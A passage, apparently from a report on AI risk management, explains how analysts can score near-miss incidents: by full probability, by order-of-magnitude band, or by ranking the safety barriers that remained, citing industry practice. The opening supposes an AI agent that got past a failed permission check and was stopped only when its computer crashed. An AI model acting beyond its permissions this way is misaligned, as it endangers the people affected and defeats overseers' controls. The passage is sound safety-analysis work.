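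An analyst can sometimes compare two events even when their scores are uncertain. Suppose that in another event at the same company, the permission check also failed, and the agent stopped only because its computer happened to crash. Only the backup was left, so the score is 0.05, about 83 times the first event's score. If the backup is ten times as likely to fail as assumed, both scores rise tenfold and their ratio stays the same, so the analyst can still be sure which event was worse.

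### Three levels of ambition

An analyst can aim for a full conditional probability, an order-of-magnitude band or a ranking by barriers.

| Type of score | What the analyst needs | Decisions it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Full conditional probability | All the important paths, failure rates measured in similar conditions, and data on which barriers fail together | Comparing an event with a numerical safety limit; adding up risk across many events |
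| Order-of-magnitude band | The main paths, and test results or a range of expert estimates for each barrier | Choosing which events to investigate first and which barriers to test or improve |
| Ranking by barriers | Which barriers failed, which one stopped the event, and evidence about those that remained | Deciding whether to pause work, whom to warn, and which of two similar events was worse |

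Analysts cannot yet estimate a full probability for most AI events. Developers may be able to measure some of the inputs, such as how often a filter blocks a known type of attack, but a single guessed input can make the result imprecise. Analysts can realistically assign a band when the developer has tested the main barriers. If the possible scores cover a factor of 100, as they do for the database, the analyst should report the whole range instead of choosing the middle band.

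The evidence also has to suit the decision. Jackson and colleagues argue that enforcing a safety limit may require cautious, upper-end estimates of risk, while rough estimates may be enough to set priorities. They warn that many current AI risk models leave out so many scenarios that their results are best treated as lower bounds on the risk. A company that compared such a result with a safety limit could wrongly conclude that its system was safe. The same model might still show correctly that a better backup would help more than a better monitor.

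Ranking near misses by barriers needs the least data, and a developer could do it now from a good incident report. The ranking can also support firm rules. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the outcomes they consider unacceptable. An AI developer could make it a rule to stop work after any event that left fewer than two tested, independent barriers before a serious accident. Staff could apply that rule on the day of the event, without agreeing on a probability.
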